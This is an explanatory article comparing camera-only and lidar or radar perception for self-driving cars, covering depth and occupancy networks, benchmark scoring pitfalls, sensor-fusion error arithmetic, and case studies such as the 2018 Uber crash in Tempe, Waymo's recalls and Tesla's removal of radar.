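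VGGT-Ω, from the University of Oxford and Meta, is among the strongest of these models in 2026. It has up to 10 billion parameters and outputs only cameras and depth maps, though its training also penalized errors in the 3D points computed from them. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 3 million sequences from public and internal datasets, including synthetic scenes and Waymo's driving data. They added 800,000 sequences selected from some 40 million videos. Conventional matching and triangulation software produced the labels for these videos, so no lidar was necessary. Increasing a smaller version's training set from about 2,000 to 2 million sequences cut the average error of its 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073.

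Networks have improved quickly on standard benchmarks. On ETH3D, a set of static scenes, the relative depth error was 3.6% for VGGT, 1.5% for Depth Anything 3 and 0.9% for VGGT-Ω. On Sintel, an animated film with fast motion, their errors were 18.9%, 11.8% and 8.1%.

### Scores that leave out scale

In a zero-shot test, researchers run a model on a dataset that was not in its training data, without adjusting the model first. This measures how well the model works in new places and with new cameras. It does not necessarily show whether the model's distances are in metres, because many zero-shot tests rescale the output to fit the true depth before scoring it, and some also add a constant shift. After rescaling, a model that outputs 1 and 2 for objects at 50 and 100 metres gets a perfect score.

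Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMetric*, tested nine one-pass models on twelve datasets without rescaling the output. VGGT-Ω had an error of 97.9% on nuScenes, so it typically placed an object 50 metres away at about 1 metre. Its 0.9% error on ETH3D must therefore measure how well it recovers the shape of the scene, not its size. The scale of such models can also drift from one batch of images to the next, according to *FoundationVIO* (2026).

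Models that do output metres still tend to estimate shape more accurately than scale. *MoGe-3* (2026) describes a single-image network whose main loss ignores scale, and a separate output gives the factor for converting the result to metres. On the seven test datasets that have both scores, its average error was about 3.5% after rescaling and shifting, and 15.0% in metres. A larger version improved the shape but not the scale, with errors of about 2.9% after the same adjustment and 15.8% in metres. *Many Eyes, One World* (2026) introduces a model for mixed camera types that underestimates distances by 12–25%, which its rescaled scores do not show.

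Yang and colleagues recovered the scale from familiar objects. They asked a model that handles images and text for a plausible range of heights for each object, then compared that range with the object's height in the reconstruction. Suppose a pedestrian is 0.034 units tall in the reconstruction and the plausible range is 1.5 to 1.9 metres. One unit is then 44 to 56 metres. If a car is 0.028 units tall and its plausible range is 1.4 to 1.6 metres, one unit is 50 to 57 metres. Only a scale of 50 to 56 metres per unit fits both objects, and each further object can narrow the range.

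When Yang and colleagues took the relative heights from human annotations, the average scale error was 4.5–7.2% with one observation per sequence and 1.1–2.2% with up to fifty. The errors were much larger when the heights came from the models' own reconstructions. On nuScenes, the correction cut VGGT-Ω's error from 97.9% to 15.2%, and the best corrected model, π³, reached 9.8%. On KITTI, no corrected model had an error below 18.8%. Familiar sizes can fix the scale to within a few percent, and most of the remaining error probably comes from flaws in the reconstruction.

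### Errors by distance

Benchmarks seldom tested depth beyond 80 to 100 metres until Schwarzkopf and colleagues released KITScenes in 2026. They recorded it in three German cities with lidars that reach beyond 400 metres, and ran existing models on it zero-shot, without fitting the scale. The table gives average relative errors. SGBM is a classical matching algorithm that needs no training.

| Model | Input | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
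|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | One image | 15.3% | 51.6% | 77.8% |
| Depth Anything 3 | One image | 27.3% | 48.1% | 70.8% |
| UniDAC | One image | 39.3% | 32.7% | 56.7% |
| SGBM | Two cameras | 24.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% |
| FoundationStereo | Two cameras | 13.1% | 16.6% | 17.9% |

All three single-image models underestimated the distance to far surfaces, starting at 75 to 125 metres. With an error of 52%, MapAnything would place a car 150 metres away at about 73 metres. Schwarzkopf and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by nearby lidar points, which leads the learned prior to favour distances that were common in training. Average scores hide the problem because, judging by the scores, only 1–2% of the tested pixels lay beyond 100 metres. MapAnything had the best overall score of the three but the worst beyond 200 metres.

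The camera pairs performed far better at long range, as geometry would suggest. Their relative errors also grew more slowly with distance than the triangulation formula predicts for a constant matching error. FoundationStereo's average matching error was 2.2 pixels within 100 metres, far above the quarter pixel in the earlier example. A few large mismatches, such as at object edges, could raise the average that much.

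Training on driving data improves results on the same kind of data. *DVGT-2* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of 5.5% on nuScenes, 7.3% on Waymo's dataset and 9.3% on DDAD, another driving dataset. The model estimates distances in metres from images alone and takes 0.27 seconds per frame with eight cameras, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 8 metres. MapAnything had an error of 56% in the paper's nuScenes test, compared with 15% at close range on KITScenes, although the set-ups differed.

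DVGT-2 trained on other drives from the same datasets, recorded with the same camera arrangements, so these driving scores are not zero-shot. It takes no camera measurements as input, so it must have learned the scale from those arrangements and scenes. The reference depth also came from MoGe-2, the network that supplied the training labels, so any mistake DVGT-2 shares with MoGe-2 is not counted. On nuScenes, the original DVGT had an error of 6.9% against such references and 13% against the lidar points.

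At 20 metres, a 13% error is 2.6 metres, more than three times the 0.8-metre error that makes a detection fail under KITTI's rule for cars. The 13% is an average over every pixel with a lidar distance, including those at the edges of objects, where errors are largest, so the typical error for a whole car may be smaller.

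## How a network infers occupied space, and where its training labels come from

A depth map stops at the nearest surface in each direction, but a car choosing a path needs to know which space around it is free, including space currently hidden from its cameras. A list of detected objects covers only the classes that the detector learned. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Occ3D* that driving datasets often leave uncommon objects, such as trash cans on the street, unlabelled. A detector trained on such data may miss a trash can, and software that relies on its list would treat the space the can occupies as free. Boxes also don't capture an object's exact shape, so a single box around an excavator with its arm extended marks the empty space under the arm as filled.

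Occupancy networks predict the state of every cell in a 3D grid. In Occ3D's version of the nuScenes scenes, each cell is 0.4 metres wide, and the grid extends 40 metres from the car in each horizontal direction and 6.4 metres vertically. That makes 200 × 200 × 16, or 640,000 cells. Each occupied cell has a class, and objects outside the listed classes get the label "general object", so a network can mark space as filled without identifying what fills it. The grid covers only nearby space, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover the 40 metres to its edge in 1.3 seconds.

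### From several images to one grid

The network has to combine several flat images into one 3D grid. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, start from the pixels:

1. A network processes each image. For every small patch, it outputs a list of numbers c that summarises what the patch shows, and a probability α_d for each possible distance d, from 4 to 45 metres in steps of one metre.
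2. Software places a copy of c at each of these distances along the patch's line of sight, weighted by its probability: c_d = α_d · c.
3. Using the known position and direction of each camera, it converts all the copies to one coordinate system and adds up those that land in the same ground cell. The cells are half a metre wide and have no height limit.
4. A further network reads the resulting overhead map and outputs, for example, which cells contain vehicles.

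If a figure in the image could be a child at 20 metres (probability 0.4) or an adult at 28 metres (probability 0.6), the network assigns part of the evidence to each place, and another camera's view can add evidence for one of them. If the network puts all the probability on one distance, the method works like pseudo-LiDAR.

*BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the grid of ground cells. It places a column of 3D points at fixed heights above each cell, projects each point into the images, and collects information from around the pixels where it lands. The network learns exactly where to look and how much weight to give each sample. This method doesn't estimate depth, so depth errors cannot put evidence in the wrong cell. However, all the cells along one line of sight draw on the same pixel, so the network must still work out which cell contains the object.

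Fixed heights cause another problem. *Height-Guided Projection Reparameterization for Camera-LiDAR Occupancy* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car 1.8 metres tall in a column that reaches 5.4 metres. The column's upper points land on whatever is behind the car in the image, such as trees. In the paper's network, HiPR, each column is only as tall as the highest lidar point in its cell, and cells without lidar points collect nothing. Adding this to a camera-only network called FB-Occ raised its mIoU (the overlap score averaged over classes) by 11 points. The lidar data consisted of one height per ground cell, but it also showed which cells contained anything.

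More than 90% of the cells in a typical scene are empty, according to *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The paper's network, SparseOcc, starts with coarse cells, splits them step by step and discards those that are probably empty. It ran almost four times as fast as a version that kept every cell, with the same accuracy. But SparseOcc cannot recover an occupied cell that it has discarded by mistake.

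### Memory and motion

A cyclist who rides behind a parked van disappears from the images. To keep track of such objects, BEVFormer stores its previous overhead map and shifts it by the car's movement, so that matching cells in the old and new maps cover the same ground. Stationary objects then line up, but moving ones do not, so the network also learns to take information from nearby cells.

*SelectOccFlow* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varies the length of the memory. At the finest scale, the network uses 16 past frames for cells that look stationary but only three for cells likely to contain something moving, because older frames would show the object somewhere else. It outputs whether each cell is occupied, its class, and its speed and direction along the ground. On OpenOcc, a benchmark that adds motion labels to nuScenes scenes, memory raised the occupancy score from 40.2% to 43.2%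 and cut the average speed error from 0.49 to 0.43 metres per second. Processing the likely moving cells separately, with a search of nearby positions in the past frames, cut the error further to 0.39. The remaining error is more than a quarter of a pedestrian's walking speed, and it is measured only on cells that the network correctly found to be occupied.

### Tesla's occupancy network

Tesla presented its occupancy network at a research workshop in June 2022 and at its AI Day that September. The network takes unprocessed brightness values from all eight cameras and combines the views in one 3D grid, which it aligns with grids from earlier moments. For each cell, it predicts whether something fills it and how that thing is moving. Tesla said the network ran in about 10 milliseconds on the car's computer. In one of the company's examples, the network showed the front section of an articulated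 bus moving before the rear one as the bus pulled away, which a single box with a single speed cannot represent.

In 2024 Tesla moved its customers to software that uses one network to turn video into driving commands. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said in October 2025 that this network can also output 3D occupancy and a reconstruction of the scene, which engineers can inspect. Tesla has not published the network's full design or its scores on public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot compare its accuracy with that of the research networks.

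### Occupancy scores with and without lidar

The best camera-only networks have an mIoU of about 45% on Occ3D's nuScenes scenes. Wang and colleagues report 44.6% for SelectOccFlow and 45.5% for ALOcc, an earlier network. HiPR, which builds on ALOcc and adds lidar, reaches 54.7%. The table gives the IoU for selected classes.

| Class | ALOcc (cameras) | HiPR (cameras and lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Road surface | 84.9% | 85.2% |
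| Sidewalk | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| Car | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Traffic cone | 36.2% | 46.2% |
| Vegetation | 47.3% | 65.4% |
| Pedestrian | 32.4% | 57.5% |
| General objects | 15.3% | 16.4% |

Lidar hardly improves the scores for flat ground, where a cell next to a road cell is usually road as well. Small distance errors lower the score much more for pedestrians, who are only one or two cells wide. Both networks score badly on general objects, but this score understates how often they detect them, because it counts a cell as wrong if the network correctly marks it as filled but gives it another class.

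How much lidar helps also depends on how good the lidar is. The nuScenes cars had a single unit with 32 beams. On OpenOccupancy, another benchmark based on their recordings, *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) reports that a fused network beat the best camera-only network by 11.2% and the best lidar-only network by 12.8%. Waymo's cars had five stronger lidars. On Occ3D's version of Waymo's data, *EFFOcc* (2024) reports an mIoU of 50.4% for lidar alone and 49.6% after adding a small camera branch. With a fifth of the training data, adding cameras raised the score from 41.6% to 43.5%. The best camera-only result in *FDR-Occ* (2026) was 31.3%, about 19 points below EFFOcc's lidar-only result, though the training set-ups differ.

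### Why thick surfaces score well

A network can raise its mIoU without locating surfaces more accurately. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a wall one cell thick. Occ3D scores only the cells that both the lidar and the cameras observed, which leaves out everything behind the wall. Suppose a network fills every cell from its predicted wall onward:

- If it places the wall one cell too near, it has filled two scored cells, of which one is right, so the IoU is 1/2.
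- If it places the wall two cells too near, the IoU is 1/3.
- If it places the wall one cell too far, no scored cell matches, and the IoU is 0.

When the distance to a wall is uncertain, a network therefore does best to place the wall at the near end of the plausible range and fill everything behind it. Many networks learn to do this when their developers exclude hidden cells from training, because training then does not penalize filling those cells. Excluding hidden cells raised FB-Occ's mIoU from 27.9% to 39.1%.

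To correct this, Liu and colleagues proposed RayIoU. The scoring program sends simulated lidar rays through the predicted grid and the true one and records the first occupied cell each ray meets. A ray counts as correct if the classes match and the distances differ by less than a threshold. The program averages the scores for thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 metres. Cells behind the first surface no longer affect a ray's score, and a small distance error no longer gives a score of zero. Some rays start from places the car passed earlier or later, which tests space that was hidden from its current position. The training choice that had raised FB-Occ's mIoU lowered its RayIoU from 35.6% to 33.5%.

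When trained without the exclusion, ALOcc has a RayIoU of 43.7% and HiPR has 50.0%. The gap narrows from 8.1 points at the 1-metre threshold to 4.6 points at 4 metres, so distance errors of a few metres account for a large part of lidar's advantage on this measure. The rest comes from larger errors and from surfaces that the camera network misses or misclassifies.

### Where the labels come from

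A network learns occupancy from grids whose correct contents someone has already worked out. Tian and colleagues write that "annotating 3D occupancy from images is impossible", because images lack accurate depth. They started from lidar recordings in which human annotators had already marked objects and classes:

1. Software merges the lidar points from a whole recording into one dense cloud. It handles moving objects separately, lining up the points inside each object's box from frame to frame, because a moving car would otherwise leave a smear.
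2. Points from frames without annotations take the most common class among their nearest annotated neighbours. The software then fits surfaces to the points to fill holes.
3. It traces rays from the lidar and the cameras to determine which cells are free, occupied or unobserved.
4. It compares the grid with labelled images and trims objects that came out too large.

Tian and colleagues compared the grid with image labels drawn by people, on part of the Waymo data. With cells 5 centimetres wide, the agreement (mIoU) was 13.3% for a single lidar scan and 58.5% for the full process. The grid labels are much better than a single scan, but they still contain errors. They also favour lidar in a benchmark, because a network with lidar receives some of the same points that the software used to build the labels, and a camera-only network gets no credit for a surface that the lidar missed.

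Lidar can also supply labels without human annotators. *TriO* (2026) describes a network that learns from individual pulses. The space between the sensor and the point that reflected the pulse counts as free, and a short stretch just behind that point counts as occupied. Radar Doppler readings provide the labels for motion.

In TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), Karpathy explained that Tesla used large networks to label video after the drive, when they could run it backward and forward and take as much time as they needed. Suppose a car is stopped 100 metres ahead of a Tesla moving at 30 metres per second. Three seconds later it is 10 metres away, where the triangulation error is a hundredth as large for the same matching error. Software can measure the distance at that point and use the Tesla's recorded motion to calculate what it was three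 seconds earlier. If the other car is moving, the software must also reconstruct its path.

Tesla's 2021 dataset contained one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects, including their distances and speeds. People checked and corrected the labels. Engineers also wrote more than 200 triggers that flagged likely mistakes, such as a mismatch between two cameras. Some triggers compared a camera with the radar, although the network would run without radar. Over seven rounds, the engineers ran the network silently in customers' cars, collected the flagged cases, corrected the labels and trained it again.

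### What depth errors cost

*BEVDepth* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2022) measured how much poor depth estimates hurt a camera-only detector on nuScenes. It did this by replacing the depth estimates in a detector that spreads image information along lines of sight, as Lift, Splat, Shoot does.

| Depth used by the detector | mAP | Position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by the detector | 28.2% | 0.77 m | 32.7% |
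| Random, spread over many distances | 24.5% | 0.84 m | 29.0% |
| Random, one distance per patch | 17.6% | 0.92 m | 22.4% |
| From lidar | 47.0% | 0.39 m | 51.5% |

Replacing the detector's predicted depth with lidar depth raised its mAP by 19 points, while replacing it with random depth lowered the mAP by only 4 when the probability was spread over many distances. Li and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because spreading the evidence this way always puts some of it at the right distance. The small drop also means that the detector had learned little about depth. Its average relative depth error on objects was 303%. It had learned useful depth for only a few pixels per object, often where the object touches the ground, because its training rewarded correct boxes and not correct distances.

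BEVDepth then trained its depth estimates directly on lidar distances, which cut the relative error to 23%. With this and other changes, it reached an NDS of 60.9% on the official test set, the first camera-only system to pass 60%. A large part of the earlier loss therefore came from how engineers trained the network. The 19-point gain from lidar was measured on a fairly weak detector from 2022, and a network that already estimates depth well would gain less.

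### What lidar labels mean for the camera-only claim

The strongest camera-only networks in these comparisons use lidar in two ways during training. Their occupancy labels are based on lidar data, and Wang and colleagues note that SelectOccFlow and earlier networks also use individual lidar points as depth labels.

The scores still measure how much a network can infer from images alone, so this does not weaken the claim that a car can do without lidar on the road. But they do not show that a company can develop the system without lidar. It could equip a few cars with lidar to collect training data and sell the rest without it, which would keep most of the cost advantage. The labels would then cover only the places where the equipped cars had driven, and the rest of the fleet would supply video without measured distances. Even Tesla has bought lidar. The manufacturer Luminar told investors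 in May 2024 that Tesla had been its largest lidar customer that quarter.

Learning from lidar also does not give a camera network lidar's accuracy. *EFFOcc* trained a small camera-only network to imitate a larger one that used both cameras and lidar. The larger network had an mIoU of 51.5%. The camera-only network had 30.1% without imitation and 32.3% with it, which closed about a tenth of the gap. The camera-only network processed only one frame at a time, and more capable ones might learn more.

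### Training without lidar

Some methods train on images alone. One approach is to render the predicted grid, calculating what a camera would see if the grid were correct, and compare the result with real images. This checks only visible surfaces. *Let Occ Flow* (2024) reports that networks trained this way tend to predict thick surfaces, because nothing corrects their predictions in hidden regions. RenderOcc compared rendered grids with depth and class labels in the images, though those labels still came from lidar. It had a RayIoU of 19.5% in Liu and colleagues' comparison, against 32.4% for BEVFormer with 3D labels.

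Newer methods build 3D labels from images. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025) and *PseudoWorld* (Schischka, Mohan and Valada, 2026) do so with existing general-purpose networks. In PseudoWorld, one network estimates depth from the camera images and another marks and tracks objects. The camera's known height above the road sets the scale. If the road appears 1.2 units below a camera mounted 1.5 metres high, each unit is 1.25 metres.

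Earlier methods of this kind merged frames only for classes that never move, such as roads and buildings, to avoid smearing moving objects. They treated every vehicle as moving, although 76% of the vehicles in nuScenes are parked or stopped. In their labels, parked cars were thin shells that vanished when they left the cameras' view. PseudoWorld tracks the centre of each object over time and merges frames for objects that stay still. For large moving vehicles, a generative model fills in the sides that the cameras did not see, so part of the label is a guess about what they look like. These changes raised RayIoU by 12.6% relative to the best earlier method without lidar or human labels.

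Schischka and colleagues define "LiDAR-free" as using no lidar data as input or as labels. This allows general-purpose depth networks, some of which may have learned from laser scans before they were applied to driving. The benchmark that measures the improvement also uses lidar-derived labels, from Occ3D.

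## Whether processing matters more than the choice of sensors

When a neural network places a car two metres too far away, the camera images may contain too little information to locate it more accurately, in which case only more or better sensors would help. Or the network may have used the information badly, in which case better software would be enough. Comparisons of whole systems mix these two causes, so testing whether processing matters more than sensors requires separating them.

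The sensing limit is the lowest error that any processing could reach with a given set of sensors. The processing shortfall is how far a real system's error lies above that limit. By definition,

error = sensing limit + processing shortfall

The lowest error that ideal processing can achieve with a set of sensors depends on the task and the conditions, so the same cameras have a different limit at noon than at midnight. Adding a sensor cannot raise this limit, because an ideal processor could ignore the new data. A camera-only system therefore beats a multi-sensor one only if fusing the data adds more error from imperfect processing than the extra sensor removes by lowering the limit.

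Most of the error in current systems may well come from software that doesn't use all the information in the sensor data. If so, better software would help more than another sensor. That would not show that cameras alone are enough, because better software also improves systems with lidar. Adding lidar can even reduce the error that comes from software, because lidar directly measures distances that a network would otherwise have to infer from images and can learn to infer badly.

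The rule that extra sensors cannot hurt holds only for an ideal processor. A real car has a limited budget, limited computing power and limited time to react, and a lidar uses some of each. Sensors can also interfere with one another, for example when two radars transmit on the same frequency.

### What processing cannot add

A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, explains why a limit exists. Let X be the scene, Y the sensor data and Z the software's output. If the software computes Z from Y alone, then

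I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. Software can lose information about the scene or put it into a more useful form, but it cannot create any.

A network's learned prior seems to break this rule, since it lets the network estimate a distance that no pixel contains. But the network has that knowledge before the image arrives. The mutual information is

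I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty before the image and H(X | Y) is what remains after it. A good prior starts the network from the right H(X). It does not increase what this particular image reveals.

Take again the figures that look equally tall, of which 95 in 100 are adults at 100 metres and five are children at 71 metres. The uncertainty before the image is

H = −0.95·log₂ 0.95 − 0.05·log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

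If the image contains nothing that separates the two groups, it supplies none of those bits. No network can then do better than answering "adult" every time, which is right in 95% of cases. More training would only make the network's estimate of the 95% more precise. The lowest possible average error in distance is 5% of 29 metres, or about 1.5 metres. A lidar pulse easily distinguishes 71 metres from 100, so it supplies all 0.29 bits.

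The inequality does not tell us how large the limit is on real roads. Real images usually contain more clues than this example allows, and each new frame adds data as the car gets closer. A stored map also counts as data, because someone recorded it at that place.

Nobody has measured the sensing limit of a car's cameras, meaning the lowest error that any processing of their images could achieve. A real system's error only shows that the limit is no higher than that error. BEVDepth's depth error fell more than tenfold with the same cameras once Li and colleagues trained it on lidar distances, so the error they removed had come from the processing. According to the French article *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, Waymo's Dolgov holds that camera-only safety levels off before a car can do without a driver. This implies that the sensing limit of cameras is too high for driverless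 cars, which improvements to date can neither confirm nor refute.

### How a second sensor can make an estimate worse

Because radar separates directions poorly, software can attach the echo from one parked car to the car beside it. Suppose that on a crowded street such mix-ups give the radar a typical error of 4 metres, while the camera's is 2 metres. Suppose also that the two errors are independent and average out to zero. The best way to combine the readings is to weight each by one over the square of its error. The radar's weight is then

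(1/4²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.2

and the combined error is

√(0.8²·2² + 0.2²·4²) ≈ 1.8 m

This is slightly better than the camera alone, even though the radar is twice as bad. Now suppose the software wrongly assumes that the radar is accurate to 0.5 metres. It gives the radar 94% of the weight, and the error rises to

√(0.06²·2² + 0.94²·4²) ≈ 3.8 m

| Weight on the radar | Error of the combined estimate |
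|---|---|
| 0% (camera alone) | 2.0 m |
| 20% (correct weight) | 1.8 m |
| 40% | 2.0 m |
| 50% (plain average) | 2.2 m |
| 94% (radar trusted to 0.5 m) | 3.8 m |

The radar lowers the sensing limit by 0.2 metres, but giving it too much weight adds a shortfall of 2 metres. The software would also calculate its own error as 0.5 metres, so the car would act on a bad estimate as if it were accurate. The weighting need not be perfect, though, because the camera and radar together still beat the camera alone as long as the software estimates the radar's error at more than about 2.4 metres.

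The result also depends on how often the software's trust in the radar is misplaced. Suppose the radar is accurate to 0.5 metres in 95 cases out of 100 and has its 4-metre error in the other five, and the software always trusts it fully. The root-mean-square error over all cases is about 1 metre, half the camera's, but in the five bad cases it is still 3.8 metres. A multi-sensor system can therefore have a much lower average error than a camera-only one and still do worse in particular situations.

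Engineers can look for such situations in the data. If the camera's error were 2 metres and the radar's 0.5, as assumed, their readings would typically differ by 2.1 metres. On the crowded street they differ by 4.5 metres, so the assumed errors are wrong.

### Musk's "sensor contention"

In August 2025 Uber's chief executive argued that solid-state lidar, at $500 a unit, had become cheap enough to include for safety. Musk replied that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", Teslarati reported. He had raised the problem of disagreeing sensors in 2021, and now added that the ambiguity increases risk, according to Futurism.

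The radar example shows how he could be right, since software that uses a fixed rule to choose which sensor to trust can do worse than a camera alone. But good fusion weights each sensor by how reliable it is in the current conditions. Distance estimates can also conflict without lidar or radar. Two overlapping cameras can give different distances for the same car, and so can estimates based on the car's apparent size and on where its tyres touch the road. Removing the radar removes a source of disagreement, but it does not correct a 10-metre error in the camera's estimate.

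As evidence, Musk claimed that Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on them since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. In November 2025 the company opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Fox News. Waymo has since had to restrict its freeway driving because of construction zones and lane closures, but its recall notices do not mention conflicts between sensors.

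In most current systems, a network learns from examples how to combine its inputs instead of using explicit weights set by an engineer, but this can also fail. In 2020, Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli of Facebook trained networks to recognise human actions in video clips. A network that received only the images was right 72.6% of the time. Adding the soundtrack lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and a map of the motion between frames lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks overfitted, matching their training clips too closely, and they did so at different times for different inputs. When the researchers adjusted how much each input counted during training, the combined networks beat the image-only one.

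A group at New York University reported in 2022 that networks with two inputs tend to rely on the one they learn from faster. Once that input has cut the training loss, little error remains to train the network to use the other. A network that neglects its radar in this way is no safer than one that uses only the other sensor.

In EFFOcc's occupancy results on Waymo's driving data, adding cameras to lidar lowered the network's score by just under one point, much less than the 19-point gap between the best camera-only result and lidar alone.

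### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with automated driving killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

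| Seconds before impact | Software's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the software classes her as a vehicle and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an "other" object, which the software treats as new and stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary; then moving along the next lane |
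| 1.5 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |
| 0.2 | Car sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

The radar first detected the pedestrian when the car was 107 metres away. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it erased the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Its design also did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from her and needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking the software allowed. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a feature Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms.

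Sensor fusion caused part of this failure. The radar had estimated her speed, but 0.4 seconds later the software treated the lidar's detection as a new object and no longer had a speed for it. In Musk's terms, the lidar won over the radar. But the software based all its later changes of classification on lidar data alone, so disagreement between sensors explains only the start of the sequence.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software drove. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for handling commands from both. These conflicts were real, but Uber resolved them after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system takes priority in which circumstances. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that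 its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber simulated the crash with a newer version of its software, from September 2018. That version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have braked in time. The result suggests that most of the error came from processing, though the simulation was Uber's own and its engineers already knew the crash in detail. Software was also not the only cause of the death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone.

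The case does not favour cameras over other sensors. The pedestrian becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, 3.6 seconds after the radar detected her. The car covered about 39 metres in those two seconds, so a system relying on that video would have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise her before it had to brake. A better camera might have shown her much earlier. Investigators found that the street was much brighter than it looked in a video from another camera in the car, and a police officer driving the same car under the same lighting could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 194 metres.

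### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls include similar cases. The recalls are usually software or map updates that the company applies to its own cars and must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. The poles stood level with the road rather than behind a kerb, according to Wessling (2024), in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*. Waymo's notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), covers all 672 of its driverless cars and lists the conditions for such a collision. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software can only score an object it has detected, so the sensors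 must have picked up the pole. Waymo changed the software and the map.

The cause is less clear for the 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributed them to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, without separating the two, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A thin chain could be a true sensing problem for lidar. At 20 metres, the points of a typical long-range unit are 3.5 centimetres apart, so a chain 2 centimetres thick can hang between two rows of them. An 8-megapixel camera has a pixel about every 1.1 centimetres at that distance. New software greatly reduced such collisions with the same sensors, so at least part of the problem was in the software. NHTSA had noted that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible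 objects", as reported in The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

In other cases the car detected the hazard and still made the wrong decision. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then went ahead before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

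Closed roads have caused the most persistent trouble. In April 2026 Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways on June 25, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November and that the company issued two more recalls days later. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which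 could enter closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Traffic cones and hand signals are not hard to detect at close range, but working out what they mean is difficult, and more lidar points would hardly help. Camera-only cars have the same weakness. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, calls the failure to recognise unusual situations reliably the common problem of Tesla and Waymo.

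These recalls are strong evidence that a car with plenty of sensors can still have a large processing shortfall, but weak evidence that lidar and radar are unnecessary. Waymo's cars already have both, so the recalls cover failures that those sensors did not prevent and leave out crashes that they averted. The notices also describe what Waymo was able to change quickly, mostly software, maps and the places where its cars may drive.

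### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla's removal of radar in 2021 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on this question, because one company changed the sensors on its existing car models. Musk overruled the company's engineers, who tried to persuade him to keep the radar, according to reports cited by Electrek (2025).

Karpathy defended the change at a research workshop in June 2021. He said that Tesla's camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was now "starting to contribute noise", according to TechTalks. He showed several drives on which the new network alone did better than the older software that combined cameras with radar. A plausible reason is that car radars of that time barely measured height, so the echo from a bridge over the road could look like a stopped car, and software that relied on the radar would brake for it.

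Correct weighting would have handled a radar that was just much less accurate than the camera. If the radar's typical error were ten times the camera's, it should get about 1% of the weight, and combining the two would still be about half a percent more accurate than using the camera alone. Saving the cost of the radar and the work of fusing its data could justify giving up such a small gain. But that argument is about money and effort rather than accuracy, and it assumes that the radar is worse at everything, including measuring speed and working in fog.

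Karpathy's comparison also changed both the network and the set of sensors at once. A cleaner test would have trained the new network twice on the same data, with and without radar. Still, Kilian Weinberger of Cornell, one of the pseudo-LiDAR researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that the reasons for dropping radar made sense because cameras had become much better at estimating depth.

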